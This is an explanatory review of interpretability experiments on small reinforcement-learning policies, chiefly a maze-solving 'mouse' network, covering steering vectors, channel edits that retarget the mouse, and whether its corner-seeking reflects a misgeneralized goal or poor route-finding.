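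In the two-number example, adding the vector at the starting square gives (1, 3) + (1, 1) = (2, 4), which doubles the mark that the cheese leaves on the activations. The later layers may respond to a doubled mark just as they do to a normal one. That would describe the one-way effect without explaining why the network works this way. The effect also isn't common to all the maze networks. In the network trained with cheese in a 6 by 6 block, Turner found that adding the vector increased cheese-seeking, at least in the one maze he reports.

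### Random numbers and other networks

To check whether any disturbance of this size would stop the mouse from pursuing the cheese, the team added random numbers of about the same magnitude as the cheese vector's entries at the same layer. The policy became incoherent, and its move probabilities no longer formed a path to the cheese or to anywhere else. By contrast, a mouse with the cheese vector subtracted still travels efficiently.

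This rules out that the cheese vector acts as mere noise, but the control is fairly weak because the random numbers disturb every part of the maze at once, while the cheese vector is zero wherever the cheese can't affect the activations. Shuffling the cheese vector's own numbers within the area they normally occupy would be a closer match. Another fair comparison is a cheese vector from a maze with the cheese somewhere else, which usually doesn't change the mouse's behaviour.

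Turner also tried the method on the other fourteen maze networks from the original study. Before looking, he gave an 80% chance that it would visibly work on at least seven of them. He counted it as working if subtracting the vector substantially reduced the number of squares from which the mouse heads for the cheese, in a maze where it goes to the cheese without the edit. The method worked on every network whose mouse ever makes a detour for cheese, though he judged this by looking at maps of the mouse's moves and gives no measurements.

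Two of the successes are qualified. The network trained with a 2 by 2 block seldom moves towards misplaced cheese even without the edit, and in the maze Turner shows, the edit changes its behaviour only at one square, right beside the cheese. With the 14 by 14 network, the edited mouse weakly avoids the cheese, and Turner suggests that a smaller coefficient might work better. Avoidance looks like a sign of subtracting too much, since a mouse that had only lost track of the cheese would have no reason to steer around it.

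The remaining network was trained with the cheese always in the top-right square. It never goes out of its way for cheese, so there is no cheese-seeking to remove, and Turner says the method works only vacuously. An experimenter can still compute a cheese vector for this network by subtracting activations as before. The vector probably isn't zero, at least in the early layers, because the pictures with and without cheese are different. Being able to compute a vector for an object is therefore no evidence that the network pursues the object. That evidence has to come from how adding or subtracting the vector changes the mouse's moves.

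### A vector for the top-right corner

Turner found the second vector after a teammate argued that if this kind of edit was as easy as Turner hoped, the maze network should yield more than one. Turner had already looked for others and failed, but Peli Grietzer had since noticed that the mouse was more inclined to go to the top-right end of the maze the closer that end was to the extreme corner of the grid. Turner thought for five minutes and tried his first idea, which worked, though he had given it a 30% chance.

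The idea was to take a maze m and make a copy, m′, with an added path to the extreme top-right. The cheese and the mouse stay where they are. The top-right vector is:

T = A(m′, c, s) − A(m, c, s)

The paper by Mini and colleagues isn't consistent about this formula. Its main text reverses the order and leaves the cheese out of one term, giving A(m, c, s) − A(m′, ∅, s). The version above follows the paper's appendix and Turner's original post, both of which subtract the original maze from the one with the added path. The main-text version is almost certainly a slip. By adding and subtracting A(m′, c, s), one can rewrite it as:

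A(m, c, s) − A(m′, ∅, s) = −T + C′

where C′ is the cheese vector for the maze with the added path. Adding this quantity would mean subtracting a top-right vector and adding a cheese vector at the same time. Each of those does next to nothing by itself, so the main-text formula is unlikely to have produced the strong effect that the paper reports.

In one of Turner's examples, the unedited mouse reaches the right-hand column of the maze, turns down and stops well short of the corner. With T added, it turns up and reaches the corner. Across the same 100 mazes, Mini and colleagues found that adding T made the mouse more likely to take the branch to the corner at the decision square. To their surprise, subtracting T didn't make the mouse less likely to take that branch, and Turner says he doesn't know why the effect is asymmetric.

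The vector usually has less effect in small mazes, and in a 3 by 3 maze it had none. Turner has no explanation for why the mouse is also harder to redirect with other edits in small mazes. It also matters that the mouse can reach the new square. In Turner's experience, an isolated empty square in the extreme corner isn't enough to make a working vector.

### Stronger doses and other mazes

Turner added the same vector to the same maze at several strengths.

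| Coefficient | What the mouse does |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Changes its behaviour slightly |
| 1 | Heads strongly for the top-right corner |
| 5 | Still goes up instead of down in the right-hand column |
| 10 | Moves mostly as it would without the edit, but is more likely to go up in the right-hand column |
| 20 | Becomes much more likely to move down or left, wherever it is |

Turner describes the vector as an attraction that can be added in small or large amounts. This fits the first two rows but not the result at a coefficient of 20. If the coefficient set the strength of a desire for the corner, the mouse should go there at every opportunity at 20, but it tends to go the other way. At that strength the activations are probably far outside the range that the later layers received in training, so the output of those layers may have little to do with the corner. Turner was more surprised that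 behaviour stayed roughly sensible at 10.

A top-right vector often works in mazes other than the one it came from. When Turner added the vector from one large maze in another, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. In a third maze, the same vector seemed to push the mouse up and then right, without quite getting it to the corner. The oddest result came from adding a vector made in a 3 by 3 maze in a much larger one, where the mouse travelled competently to the middle.

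The vector probably marks a position in the picture, which would explain why the mouse went to the centre of the large maze. A small maze sits in the middle of the picture with solid wall around it, so its top-right corner is near the centre of the grid. If the vector encoded "the top-right of whatever maze this is", the mouse should have gone to the large maze's corner. One example isn't enough to confirm the explanation, but it would be easy to repeat the experiment with small mazes of different sizes and see whether the mouse's destination shifts as expected.

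### Both vectors at once

The experimenter can apply both edits together by replacing A with A − C + T. Turner, Mini and colleagues found that the mouse then ignores the cheese and goes to the extreme top-right corner. They had expected the two vectors might interfere. They support the combined result with a worked example, and they claim in the appendix only that the vectors "sometimes" don't interfere.

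The combined result is easy to overrate because both edits push the mouse toward the corner branch at the decision square, so a mouse that goes that way could be responding to either one. Their effects can be told apart only elsewhere in the maze. Near the cheese, one can check whether the mouse still turns aside for it, and in the right-hand column, whether it goes up to the corner or settles lower down.

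One reader of Turner's post proposed a more exact test. Let F(a, b) be the change in the output of the next few layers when the experimenter adds a times the cheese vector and b times the top-right vector. The effects are additive if:

F(a, b) = F(a, 0) + F(0, b)

The published results suggest that something like this holds when a is negative, b is positive and neither is too large. The reader was puzzled that both vectors stop working just where their coefficients change sign. Plotting F for small values of a and b would show whether the response bends sharply at zero or fades gradually. The vectors may combine so well partly because their effects are local. When the cheese is far from the corner, the two vectors mostly alter different parts of the 16 by 16 grids, so the next layers process them largely separately.

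### What the one-way effects imply

The mouse's behaviour had already shown that it doesn't simply head for the corner, or move up and right, regardless of cheese. The edit counts more against the hypothesis that the mouse wants only cheese and lacks the skill to reach it, because the mouse still sets off confidently for the top right when the cheese signal is gone. A defender of the hypothesis can again reply that the mouse is going where it learned to look for cheese. An experimenter could also get much the same evidence without access to the network's activations, by taking the cheese out of the maze.

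Adding the cheese vector helps test, in a way observation alone can't, whether the mouse ignores distant cheese because the signal is faint halfway through the network. If so, doubling the signal should sometimes make the mouse go to the cheese. It doesn't, which counts against this explanation. The evidence is limited because the vector comes from the same maze, so if the cheese barely changes the activations there, doubling that change still leaves it small. A stronger signal also wouldn't help a mouse that registers the cheese well but can't work out the route.

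The failure of addition is equally a problem for a simple version of the several-goals hypothesis, in which a cheese goal and a corner goal compete and the vector sets the strength of the cheese goal. If that were right, adding the vector should tip some close decisions towards the cheese. The hypothesis could still hold if other features of the maze, such as the distance from the cheese to the corner, decide whether the cheese goal is active at all. Mini and colleagues believe something close to this about the mouse, but the addition result does not favour it over bad route-finding as an explanation.

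The top-right vector is even less help in choosing between the hypotheses, because all of them can explain why the mouse goes to the corner when T is added. If the mouse seeks the corner, T could give it a better route there. If it has a habit of moving up and right, T could give it a passage that suits the habit. If it seeks cheese, T could make the corner seem a likelier place to find it. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks a priority for going to the corner, and that adding T raises it. But subtracting T should then lower the priority, and the mouse goes to the top right often enough for a drop in those visits to show.

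A reader of Turner's post offered a simpler account, in which T changes what the network detects about the maze but not its values. Perhaps the mouse scores places by how far up and right they are, with a bonus for cheese. T came from adding a path to the extreme top-right corner, so adding T makes the later layers respond as though that path existed, and the corner becomes the highest-scoring place. In a maze without the path, subtracting T has nothing to remove, which would explain the asymmetry. Another reader doubted this account. If the layer also contains some tendency towards the top right that the network has computed from the layout, subtracting T should weaken that tendency whether or not there is a path. This reader suggested trying the edit at a later layer, where such a tendency is more likely to appear.

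Turner leans towards saying that T makes the network "want" the corner more, though he says he could change his mind. By "want" he means only that something influences the policy to steer towards the corner in certain contexts. A mouse with a good habit of following passages up and to the right would also want the corner in this sense.

More recently, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, tested vectors of this kind on a different network, a small policy trained to walk to a goal by either of two routes. To make the policy prefer one route, they used a common method: they averaged the activations from runs along that route and subtracted the average from runs along the other. The unedited policy took the upper route with probability 0.43 and the lower with probability 0.57. The method failed, as the edit meant to favour the upper route gave that route a probability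 of 0.41, and the edit meant to favour the lower route gave that one 0.52, no better than adding a random vector.

The method fails because this policy, like the mouse's, has no memory. At the square where the routes split, it receives the same picture and computes the same activations h whichever way it then goes, so the difference there is h − h = 0. Any difference in the averages comes from squares the policy reached after choosing. The cheese vector avoids this problem because it is computed from two different pictures, but this also means it can capture only what a change in the picture does to the activations.

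Poupart and colleagues' own method does steer the policy. For each move in a set of runs, they calculate which change in the activations would make that move more probable, weight it by how well the run served the chosen aim, and average the results into a single edit. The edit raised the probability of the upper route to 0.82 when that was the aim, and of the lower route to 0.83 when that was the aim. So adding fixed numbers to a network's activations doesn't always produce one-way effects. But Poupart and colleagues chose which route to reward, so this doesn't show which route, if either, the policy was pursuing before the edit.

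## Does the edited signal carry a desire or a location?

Adding the cheese vector had almost no effect. To explain this, Peli Grietzer suggested that the vector affects whether the network detects cheese in one particular part of the image. If so, subtracting the vector stops the network from detecting the cheese at that location. Adding it strengthens the signal that cheese is there, which makes no difference because the network has already detected it.

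Mini and colleagues tested two predictions of this idea. A mouse with the vector subtracted should behave like an unedited mouse in the same maze without cheese. The vector should also work in other mazes, as long as the cheese is in the same place in the picture.

### Comparison with hidden cheese

For the first prediction, Mini and colleagues compared the move probabilities at every square of a maze under the two conditions. They label each maze by its seed, the number the program uses to generate it. In seeds 0 and 12 the edited mouse behaved just as it would without cheese, but in seed 7 it didn't. They say that a few mazes are like seed 7, but they don't count the matches and mismatches. They conclude that hiding the cheese is an important but incomplete approximation to what the vector does.

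The mismatch in seed 7 may simply be due to the maze's small size. The vector can be wrong only in activations that depend on both the cheese and the mouse. Seed 7 is a 5 by 5 maze, which covers only about 3 by 3 numbers in each channel, so nearly every activation that matters can depend on both. If this is the reason, mismatches should be common in small mazes and rare in large ones.

Even a perfect match would not show that the mouse has stopped seeing the cheese, because a mouse that saw the cheese but had lost all interest in it would also move as if the cheese weren't there.

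The second prediction better distinguishes the two. The vector from seed 0 also works in seed 795, which has different walls but the same cheese location. It has no effect in seed 3. Judging by eye from several mazes, the team found that a vector often transfers if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. Two squares span a little over one number in the 16 by 16 grid, so this tolerance may just reflect how coarse the grid is.

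If the vector encoded a general appetite for cheese, subtracting it should work in any maze, wherever the cheese is. The transfer results count against this. They leave open whether the vector encodes "there is cheese here" or "go here", since both refer to a particular place.

### Blinding an agent in CoinRun

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues made this kind of edit earlier, with better measurements, in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). They trained a network to play CoinRun, in which the agent must reach a coin while dodging buzzsaws and moving enemies, and then tried to blind it to one kind of object at a time.

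At the third of the network's five convolutional layers, they found directions in the activations that respond to particular objects. A direction v is a list of weights, one for each channel. They changed the next layer so that it ignores activity along v. If a is the list of activations at one position in the grid, the next layer now in effect receives:

a′ = a − (v·a / ‖v‖²) v

The subtracted term is the part of a that lies along v. The edit permanently changes the weights, but it has the same effect as removing that part of the activations at every step. Each v lies mostly along one channel, so the edit nearly disconnects that channel.

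They ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it collided with when it failed.

| Agent | Fails at buzzsaw | Fails at enemy moving left | Fails at enemy moving right | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to miss buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to miss enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
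| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits were quite precise. The rise in collisions with enemies moving right is probably not a flaw, because enemies can turn round.

The last row is equivalent to a maze without cheese. If the first edit had made the agent completely blind to buzzsaws, it would have failed at them about 32% of the time. The rise from 0.37% to 12.76% is 39% of the increase that complete blindness would have caused. Hilton and colleagues repeated the procedure and reached at most about 50% of that increase before the agent's other abilities suffered, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The mouse study has no comparable figure for how completely subtraction hides the cheese.

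Hilton and colleagues say their edit made the agent blind to buzzsaws, but an agent that still saw buzzsaws and had stopped avoiding them would also collide with them. The evidence for blindness is that the edited direction responds to the appearance of a buzzsaw. Applying the same test to the mouse means checking what individual channels respond to.

### The cheese-tracking channels

Grietzer looked through the channels that the cheese vector alters and noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. When he set the whole channel to zero, the mouse became slightly but reliably less inclined to go for the cheese, and its behaviour seemed otherwise unchanged. The team then inspected all 128 channels at that layer and found eleven whose pattern of activity moves with the cheese, which they call the cheese-tracking channels. They chose these by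 eye, so they may have missed channels that record the cheese's position less obviously.

A channel can visibly follow the cheese and still carry other information, such as where the nearby walls are. Mini and colleagues checked for this by resampling. They ran the network on one maze but replaced the eleven channels' activations with those the network computed for a second maze, leaving the other 117 channels unchanged. If the eleven carry only the cheese's position, the mouse should behave normally when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes and, when the positions differ, as if its own cheese had moved.

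Across 200 mazes, resampling the channels' activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely move at the decision square 40% of the time, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. So the channels affect the mouse mainly through the cheese's position, though Mini and colleagues take the 11% as a sign that the channels also have some other, weaker influence.

The natural benchmark for the 40% is how often the mouse's choice changes when the real cheese moves to the position it has in the second maze, but the paper doesn't report that. The benchmark shouldn't be 100%, because even moving the real cheese wouldn't always change the choice. The mouse may head for the corner both before and after the move.

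A second measure gave a weaker result. For 30 mazes, the team computed the move probabilities at every free square, with and without resampling, and averaged the change. As a control, they did the same with eleven channels picked at random from the rest.

| Resampled channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

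The cheese's position makes a difference of 0.38 percentage points for the cheese-tracking channels and practically none for the others. But the 0.88% is more than two thirds of the 1.26%, and higher than either figure for the control channels. It should be close to zero if the cheese-tracking channels carried only the cheese's position.

Turner thought these numbers somewhat weaker than he would expect if the hypothesis were true. The team suggest that they may have picked channels with unusually large effects on the mouse's moves, so that any disturbance to them shows up more. They support this by comparing channel 55 with only one randomly chosen channel, 52, which is limited evidence. Resampling channel 55 changed the probabilities by 0.18% with the cheese in the same place and 0.31% with it elsewhere, while for channel 52 both figures were 0.06%.

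Their other reservation, that the average gives every square equal weight, is more convincing, because most squares don't affect where the mouse ends up. Suppose a maze has 100 free squares, and resampling completely reverses the mouse's choice at the fork but changes nothing else. The mouse goes to a different destination, yet the average change is only 1%. An average of 1.26% is therefore compatible with a changed decision in 40% of mazes. A reader of the original post suggested treating the mouse's moves as a chain of random steps and calculating where it would spend its time, which would give more weight to the squares that matter.

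The procedure may also have weakened the effect. The paper describes generating a new maze for each channel. In the random condition, the eleven channels could then have indicated eleven different cheese locations, which would disrupt the network more than it would redirect the mouse.

Individual examples are easier to interpret. When the replacement activations came from a maze with cheese near the top right, the mouse went to that spot. When they came from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, it mostly went to the top right anyway. An unedited mouse often fails to go to real cheese in such places too. We would expect this if the channels encode a location and later layers determine whether the mouse goes there.

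### Changing one activation

Turner guessed that he could redirect the mouse by moving the positive activations in channel 55. The experimenter chooses a target square and sets the activation at the corresponding position in the channel's 16 by 16 grid to +5.5 at every step. The other 32,767 activations stay the same, including those that mark the real cheese. The mouse then often goes to the target and ignores the cheese, although some squares are much harder to steer it to than others. Steering the mouse to a chosen square this way is called retargeting.

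The team chose +5.5 by trying different values in seed 0. Real cheese normally produces about 0.6 in channel 55, so the false signal is about nine times as strong. Adding the cheese vector only doubles the normal signal. The channel 55 edit may therefore work where adding the vector fails because it is stronger, and not only because it signals cheese in a new place. A fairer comparison would put the same +5.5 on the real cheese and on an empty square.

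The team also replaced all of channel 55 with an artificial grid that was slightly negative everywhere except at the target. The mouse was about as easy to retarget, and the real cheese attracted it slightly less, presumably because the edit had erased that cheese from the channel. The channel's negative numbers therefore seem to matter little.

During the original edit, channel 55 marks one place while the other ten channels still mark the real cheese, and the mouse can still find its way around. Mini and colleagues point out that if the network had used the cheese to work out where the top right was, these contradictory signals might have ruined its navigation.

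### Belief or motivation?

A reader commenting on the post where Mini and colleagues first presented these results questioned their description of channel 55 as part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivation". The reader thought it at least as likely that the channel simply encodes the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change that belief rather than the motivation.

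This is a good argument. Someone who wants cheese wants it just as much when it moves from the kitchen to the cellar, and only their belief about where to find it changes. Channel 55 changes whenever the cheese moves, as a belief would. *High-level interpretability*, a 2023 post about detecting objectives inside AI systems, uses a thermostat as an example of a simple system with an objective. A thermostat compares a temperature reading, which is like a belief, with a setting, which is like a desire. You can switch off the heating by holding a match to the thermometer or by turning down the dial, but only the dial changes the target temperature. The channel 55 edit seems closer to holding up the match, because it changes the network's information about where the cheese is rather than its goal.

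Turner replied that an edit changes the mouse's motivation if it changes where the mouse "thinks" the cheese is. By motivation he means a part of the network's computation that "locally attracts the agent to a target portion of the maze". When the maze contains cheese, the target follows it. He added that motivation must ultimately be made of simple operations that aren't themselves motivations, and that seeing this will feel odd the first few times.

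Turner is right that we shouldn't expect to find a number that is a desire by itself. A thermostat's setting is only a number too. But the setting and the temperature reading do different jobs, even though both are mechanical, so a mechanical explanation can still distinguish a desire from a location. Turner's definition covers the whole circuit, including whatever first picks out the cheese's yellow pixels. Even if we accept that definition, we can ask what channel 55 contributes to the circuit, and the evidence suggests that it contributes the cheese's location.

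Some evidence suggests that a network represents an object's location mainly when it uses that location. *High-level interpretability* reports an experiment with probes, small models trained to read a given fact from a network's activations. The probes recovered the cheese's location better from the middle and later layers of a cheese-seeking maze network than from those of a corner-seeking network or one with random weights. When the maze also contained a red gem that the cheese-seeking network had no reason to pursue, its layers carried about as much information about the gem as those of the random network. Finding the cheese's location in the later layers is therefore a clue that the network pursues cheese, but not proof. Probes did better than chance even on the random network, and according to the post, its criteria can't yet separate an objective from other information used in choosing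 actions.

Grietzer gave a different reason for talking about motivation. Several channels encode the cheese's location, but they seem to start computations that encourage the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. He called each channel a "perceptual gate" to one of these computations.

This claim is easier to test than Turner's, because eleven copies of one belief should all have the same effect. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 works only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner. Ulisse Mini also estimated how much each activation contributes to the output, and found signs that the later layers use channels 42 and 55 very differently. But the difference could also come from route-finding, if channel 42 feeds a part of the network that finds routes in only one region. The team say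 they don't yet understand how the later layers use any of these channels. Channels that act as perceptual gates would also still carry perceptual information. If Grietzer is right, they supply the cheese's location to later computations, which pursue it.

The critic accepted that motivation reduces to simple operations but still doubted that editing beliefs could control a capable agent. Suppose we want a robot to put the red balls in the blue basket. If we can edit only its beliefs, we have to convince it of a false situation in which its existing aims lead it to do that, and a robot that makes complicated plans may respond in some other way. The critic would use the word "values" only for parts of an agent, if it has any, that let us reliably control whole classes of behaviour.

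The edits to the mouse's network fail this test. An edit to its values might make the mouse seek a red gem wherever the gem was, but to edit channel 55, the experimenter has to choose where the mouse should go and enter that position. The test may be too strict for such a simple network, though. The mouse had only cheese to fetch in training, so it never needed a changeable setting for what to fetch. Its equivalent of the thermostat's dial may be built into the fixed weights of the later layers, which make the mouse tend to move toward any sign of cheese. If so, failing to find a dial among the activations wouldn't show that the mouse has no goal. The critic also allowed that agents trained by reinforcement learning might lack anything like a utility function, the textbook example of explicit values.

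Turner agreed that retargeting probably isn't a practical way to control very advanced AI, and said he was more interested in how training produces motivations. The critic's prediction about complicated plans is still hard to check. Researchers have found an agent that plans many moves ahead by searching in both directions, but its environment makes retargeting infeasible, according to *Searching for Goals*.

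A network trained to fetch several objects may come closer to having an adjustable setting for which one it pursues. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a University of Cape Town master's thesis, describes an agent trained on the game Heist. The agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks and reach a gem. In a test maze with no locks and one object in each of four arms, it still went for the blue key first 93% of the time. When the experimenter added 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer, it went for the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 instead sent it to the red key in 52% of trials.

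This edit doesn't specify a location, so it looks more like a change in what the agent wants. But the thesis gives another explanation. Activations in this network rise as the agent collects keys, so raising them all makes them resemble activations from later in the game, when the blue key is already gone. The agent may go for the green key because the edit again gives it a false belief, this time about its own progress.

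The CoinRun network studied by Hilton and colleagues estimates its chance of success as well as choosing moves, which suggests a better way to tell a false sighting from an edit that merely pushes the agent. When the network once mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, its estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for one step. When it mistook the agent's own crouching figure for a buzzsaw, the estimate fell from 94% to 85%. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour, so a false sighting can change a network's prediction alone.

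The maze network also estimates its future reward. If setting +5.5 in channel 55 makes the network falsely detect cheese, that estimate should rise as the mouse gets close to the empty target square, whereas there is no particular reason for it to rise if the edit only pushes the mouse towards the square. Mini and colleagues report only the edit's effect on the mouse's moves.

### Where seeing ends and choosing begins

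Another reader of the original post was fairly sure that the edited mouse just stops seeing the cheese, and proposed trying the same subtraction at other layers. The reader expected it to work in layers where the network is still mostly decoding the picture. The layer where it stops working would be where the network has started to plan its moves.

In the input image, adding cheese changes the same few pixels wherever the mouse is. Subtracting a cheese vector made from pixels would therefore erase the cheese exactly, and the mouse would behave as if there were none.

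At the output, the network gives each move a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose that at the starting square the cheese raises the score for "right" by 2, because the route to it starts with a step right. Subtracting a vector made from these scores would lower the score for "right" by 2 at every square, which is correct at the start but wrong wherever the route to the cheese goes left or down. The subtraction must work at the input and will almost certainly fail at the output, so it must stop working somewhere in between.

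Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, identified walls and pathways as basic features in a network trained on mazes. According to *High-level interpretability*, the early layers of the maze networks detect something close to paths, the middle layers detect objects such as the cheese, and the later layers seem to contain more abstract features like "go left". Subtraction does work in the middle of the network. If this rough picture is right, it should also work in earlier layers and fail at some point in the later ones.

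However, the layer where subtraction fails would be harder to interpret than the proposal suggests. Subtraction would also fail at a layer that recorded the cheese's position relative to the mouse, which is still a location, not a choice. And because the network has connections that carry earlier activations past intermediate layers, the same layer may contain both a picture of the maze and the beginnings of a decision.

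Nobody appears to have published this test for the mouse. Neither the post nor the paper by Mini and colleagues compares the effects of subtracting the vector at different layers.

The Heist study comes closest to addressing this question. It trained probes at different layers to recover which object the agent was after and which direction it should move in.

| Layer | Accuracy for target object | Accuracy for direction |
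|---|---|---|
| First convolutional (1a) | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| 2a | 96.6% | 42.7% |
| 3a | 99.3% | 63.6% |
| Last convolutional (4a) | 97.6% | 51.7% |
| First fully connected | 87.5% | 62.9% |
| Second fully connected | 76.8% | 67.3% |
| Last fully connected | 20.4% | 21.1% |

A fully connected layer combines information from the whole grid at once. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* interprets these figures as two stages, in which the network first identifies its target and then works out how to reach it. The order looks right, but the stages overlap a good deal, because layer 3a is the best layer for identifying the target and already does slightly better on direction than the first fully connected layer.

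Adding a constant steered the Heist agent at every convolutional layer, but it worked better for some objects than for others. The edit could send the agent to the gem in 50% of trials at the first layer, 12% at layer 2a and 3% at the last layer. The thesis suggests that early edits bypass the learned collection order because they come before the network has selected a target. But this edit is quite different from subtracting a cheese vector, and the experimenter had to search for constants that worked. The maze network and the code for editing it are public, so someone could run the proposed test directly on the mouse.

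## Does the mouse prefer the corner or fail to find the way to the cheese?

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a study from July 2023, found several channels with a simple relation to the mouse's next move in the maze network's last convolutional layer. This layer feeds the fully connected layers that produce the move probabilities. Channel 121 has high activation when the route to the cheese leads up. In unfamiliar mazes, its activation is often high when up leads to the corner instead, and the mouse goes up anyway. The study's title describes this as a misgeneralized goal, but its summary says the channels are "not robust" in unfamiliar mazes, which would also be true if the network were failing to find the way to the cheese.

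### A channel for going up

The author began with two mazes that differ by a single wall. In one the mouse must go up to get the cheese and in the other it must go right, so an activation with the same value in both can't represent that difference. Channel 121 differed the most between the two. The author then rotated both mazes to get eight versions and added up the channel's activations in each. The total was about 36 in the two versions where the mouse must go up, and between 1.4 and 10.4 in the other six. Adding up the activations loses little information, because this layer has no negative ones and the high values occur only around the mouse.

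The pattern also appeared in random 25 by 25 mazes. A total above 30 meant that the way to the cheese almost certainly led up, but only if the cheese was in the 5 by 5 block where training had put it. To see how this affects the mouse's choice, the author put the mouse at the decision square in 1,000 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar mazes, all with a total above 30, and recorded its most probable move. The author did the same for channel 73, which is high when the way to the cheese leads right.

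| High channel | Mazes | Cheese that way, mouse goes | Corner that way, mouse goes | Cheese that way, mouse doesn't go | Corner that way, mouse doesn't go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 121 (up) | Familiar | 99.5% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.3% |
| 121 (up) | Unfamiliar | 34.7% | 60.4% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| 73 (right) | Familiar | 98% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 73 (right) | Unfamiliar | 33% | 65% | 0% | 2% |

In the unfamiliar mazes, the mouse goes up about 95% of the time when channel 121 is high, although up leads to the cheese in only 39% of those mazes. The results for channel 73 are so similar that the author triple-checked whether the same calculation had been run twice by mistake.

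The contrast between familiar and unfamiliar mazes is probably exaggerated. The author points out that in familiar mazes the decision square is on average closer to both the cheese and the corner, and that the study doesn't control for this. The base rates also differ. When the cheese may be anywhere, the way to it often leads down or left, while the way to the corner mostly leads up or right. Suppose that up leads to the cheese at 20 forks and to the corner at 50, and that the channel is high at 15 of the 20 and 25 of the 50. Then 25 of its 40 high readings, or about 62%, lead to the corner, even though the channel is high at 75% of the cheese forks and only 50% of the corner forks. The 60% in the table therefore doesn't show that channel 121 favours the corner.

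No single channel determines the mouse's move. In 4.4% of the unfamiliar mazes, channel 121 is high and going up leads to the cheese, but the mouse goes another way, so something else outweighed a strong and correct signal. In familiar mazes, the mouse sometimes resists a misleading signal. Channel 73 is high and going right leads to the corner in 2% of them, and in those mazes the mouse never goes right.

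### Switching the channel off

These figures show only that the channel and the move are correlated. To test whether one causes the other, the author generated 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, so the mouse should seldom need to go up to reach it. These mazes were 15 by 15, because in 25 by 25 mazes the mouse hardly ever reaches cheese in that corner. The author compared full runs of the unedited policy with runs in which channel 121 was set to zero throughout.

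| | Unedited mouse finds cheese | Unedited mouse doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Edited mouse finds cheese | 36.6% | 15.7% |
| Edited mouse doesn't | 3.5% | 42.2% |

Success rose from 40% to 52%. The post's four figures add up to only 98%, without explanation, but the missing 2% is too small to cancel the gain. Some runs differ by chance because the program picks moves at random, but chance alone should produce about as many losses as gains, and here gains outnumber losses by more than four to one.

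The author concludes that high values in channel 121 make the mouse go up, and that this is usually harmful in these mazes. Both conclusions seem right. The edit only took something away, so it can't have taught the network a route to the cheese, but that doesn't mean the mouse knew the way all along. A mouse with a weaker tendency to go up and an unchanged tendency to go right will drift towards the bottom-right corner whether or not there is cheese in it. Repeating the experiment with no cheese in the maze would show how much of the gain comes from this drift.

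The study also doesn't compare the result with zeroing some other channel. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, ran this kind of control on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto target squares. They found 59 channels that seem to store planned moves, and erased what those channels had carried over from earlier steps. The share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the 37 remaining channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen planning channels, so the difference wasn't just due to the number of channels.

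### Many small pushes

In the eight rotated mazes, four channels besides 121 and 73 also vary with the direction of the path to the cheese. Channel 21 is high when the path leads down or left, channel 112 when it leads left, and channels 17 and 123 when it leads down. The author checked only 121 and 73 in random mazes, so the other labels are tentative. A network trained on less regular mazes may not have channels that match directions this clearly, because this generator puts corridors and walls at fixed positions in a grid, and on many squares the mouse can move only along one axis.

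From these results the author proposes that the network contains many components, each of which responds to different features of the picture and pushes for a particular move. The last layers combine the pushes. If pᵢ(a) is the push from component i for move a, the total is roughly:

P(a) = p₁(a) + p₂(a) + … + pₖ(a)

At the decision square, the mouse takes the branch to the cheese if P is larger for it than for the branch to the corner. Suppose two components push for up with strengths 3 and 2, and a third pushes for right with strength 4. The mouse goes up, because the total for up is 5. Without the component of strength 2, that total falls to 3 and the mouse goes right. This would explain why zeroing channel 121 changed the outcome in some mazes but not in most, since removing one push changes the mouse's choice only when the totals are close.

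The author also zeroed the 16 channels that seemed most important for the original pair of mazes. The move probabilities changed a lot, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese and not to the corner. The author takes this to mean that the information is spread over many channels, but has little confidence in the test. Channel 121 is often near zero anyway, so zeroing it leaves the network in a state that is common for it, but channel 7 of this layer ranges from about 20 to 55, so the later layers would never normally receive a zero from it.

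One reader of the post said that this is basically shard theory's picture, in which several motivational circuits become active in different contexts, and the author agreed that it fits. But pushes can compete while serving the same goal. Taufeeque and colleagues built a Sokoban level with two equally good paths from a box to the same target. The channels for both paths were active at first, and the slightly stronger path soon suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both paths stayed active. The mouse's channels also don't divide into a cheese group and a corner group, though one might expect them to if each group served its own goal. Channel 121 is high on the way to the cheese in some mazes and on the way to the corner in others. If there is a division, it must come earlier in the network.

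### Wrong about the cheese or right about the corner

A high value in channel 121 might mean "the way to the cheese is up". If so, the channel is wrong in many unfamiliar mazes, and the mouse goes to the corner because it has misjudged the route, which is a failure of skill. A high value might instead mean "the way to the current target is up", in which case the channel may be right every time and the target in those mazes is the corner. Zeroing the channel can't distinguish the two, because removing an upward push helps the mouse reach cheese at the bottom under either interpretation.

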